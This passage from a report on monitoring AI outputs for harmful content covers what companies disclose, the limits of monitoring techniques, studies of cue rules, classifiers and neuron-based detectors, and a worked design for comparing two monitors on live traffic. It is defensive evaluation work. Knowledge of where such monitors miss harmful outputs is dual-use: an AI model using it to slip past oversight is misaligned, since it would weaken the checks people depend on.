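Companies decide which of these results to publish and in how much detail. Anthropic, for example, withheld the names of the organisations in its October report and gave fewer details of each case, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

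None of these deployments directly compared a cue rule with a fitted model on the same live traffic. Cunningham and colleagues compared trained classifiers with each other, and the GOV.UK Chat team never trained the model needed for a comparison. Shone and Dunlap (2026) came closer in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, but they worked with open-weight models rather than a live product. They detected harmful text using individual neurons, which needed no labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

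An operator could run the missing comparison without knowing how many positives both rules miss. Both rules would run in the background on the same traffic and flag the same number of outputs. Reviewers would then read every flagged output without knowing which rule had flagged it. Each rule's sensitivity is the number of positives it catches divided by the same unknown total, so the ratio of the two sensitivities equals the ratio of positives caught.

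Suppose that in a week's 10,000 outputs, the cue rule catches 14 positives and the model catches 16, with 12 in common. The rule's sensitivity is then 88% of the model's, however many positives both missed. But they differ on only six positives, four caught only by the model and two caught only by the rule, and that split could easily be chance. If the two-to-one split continued, an 80% chance of a statistically significant result would require about 70 positives caught by only one method, or roughly 12 weeks of traffic.
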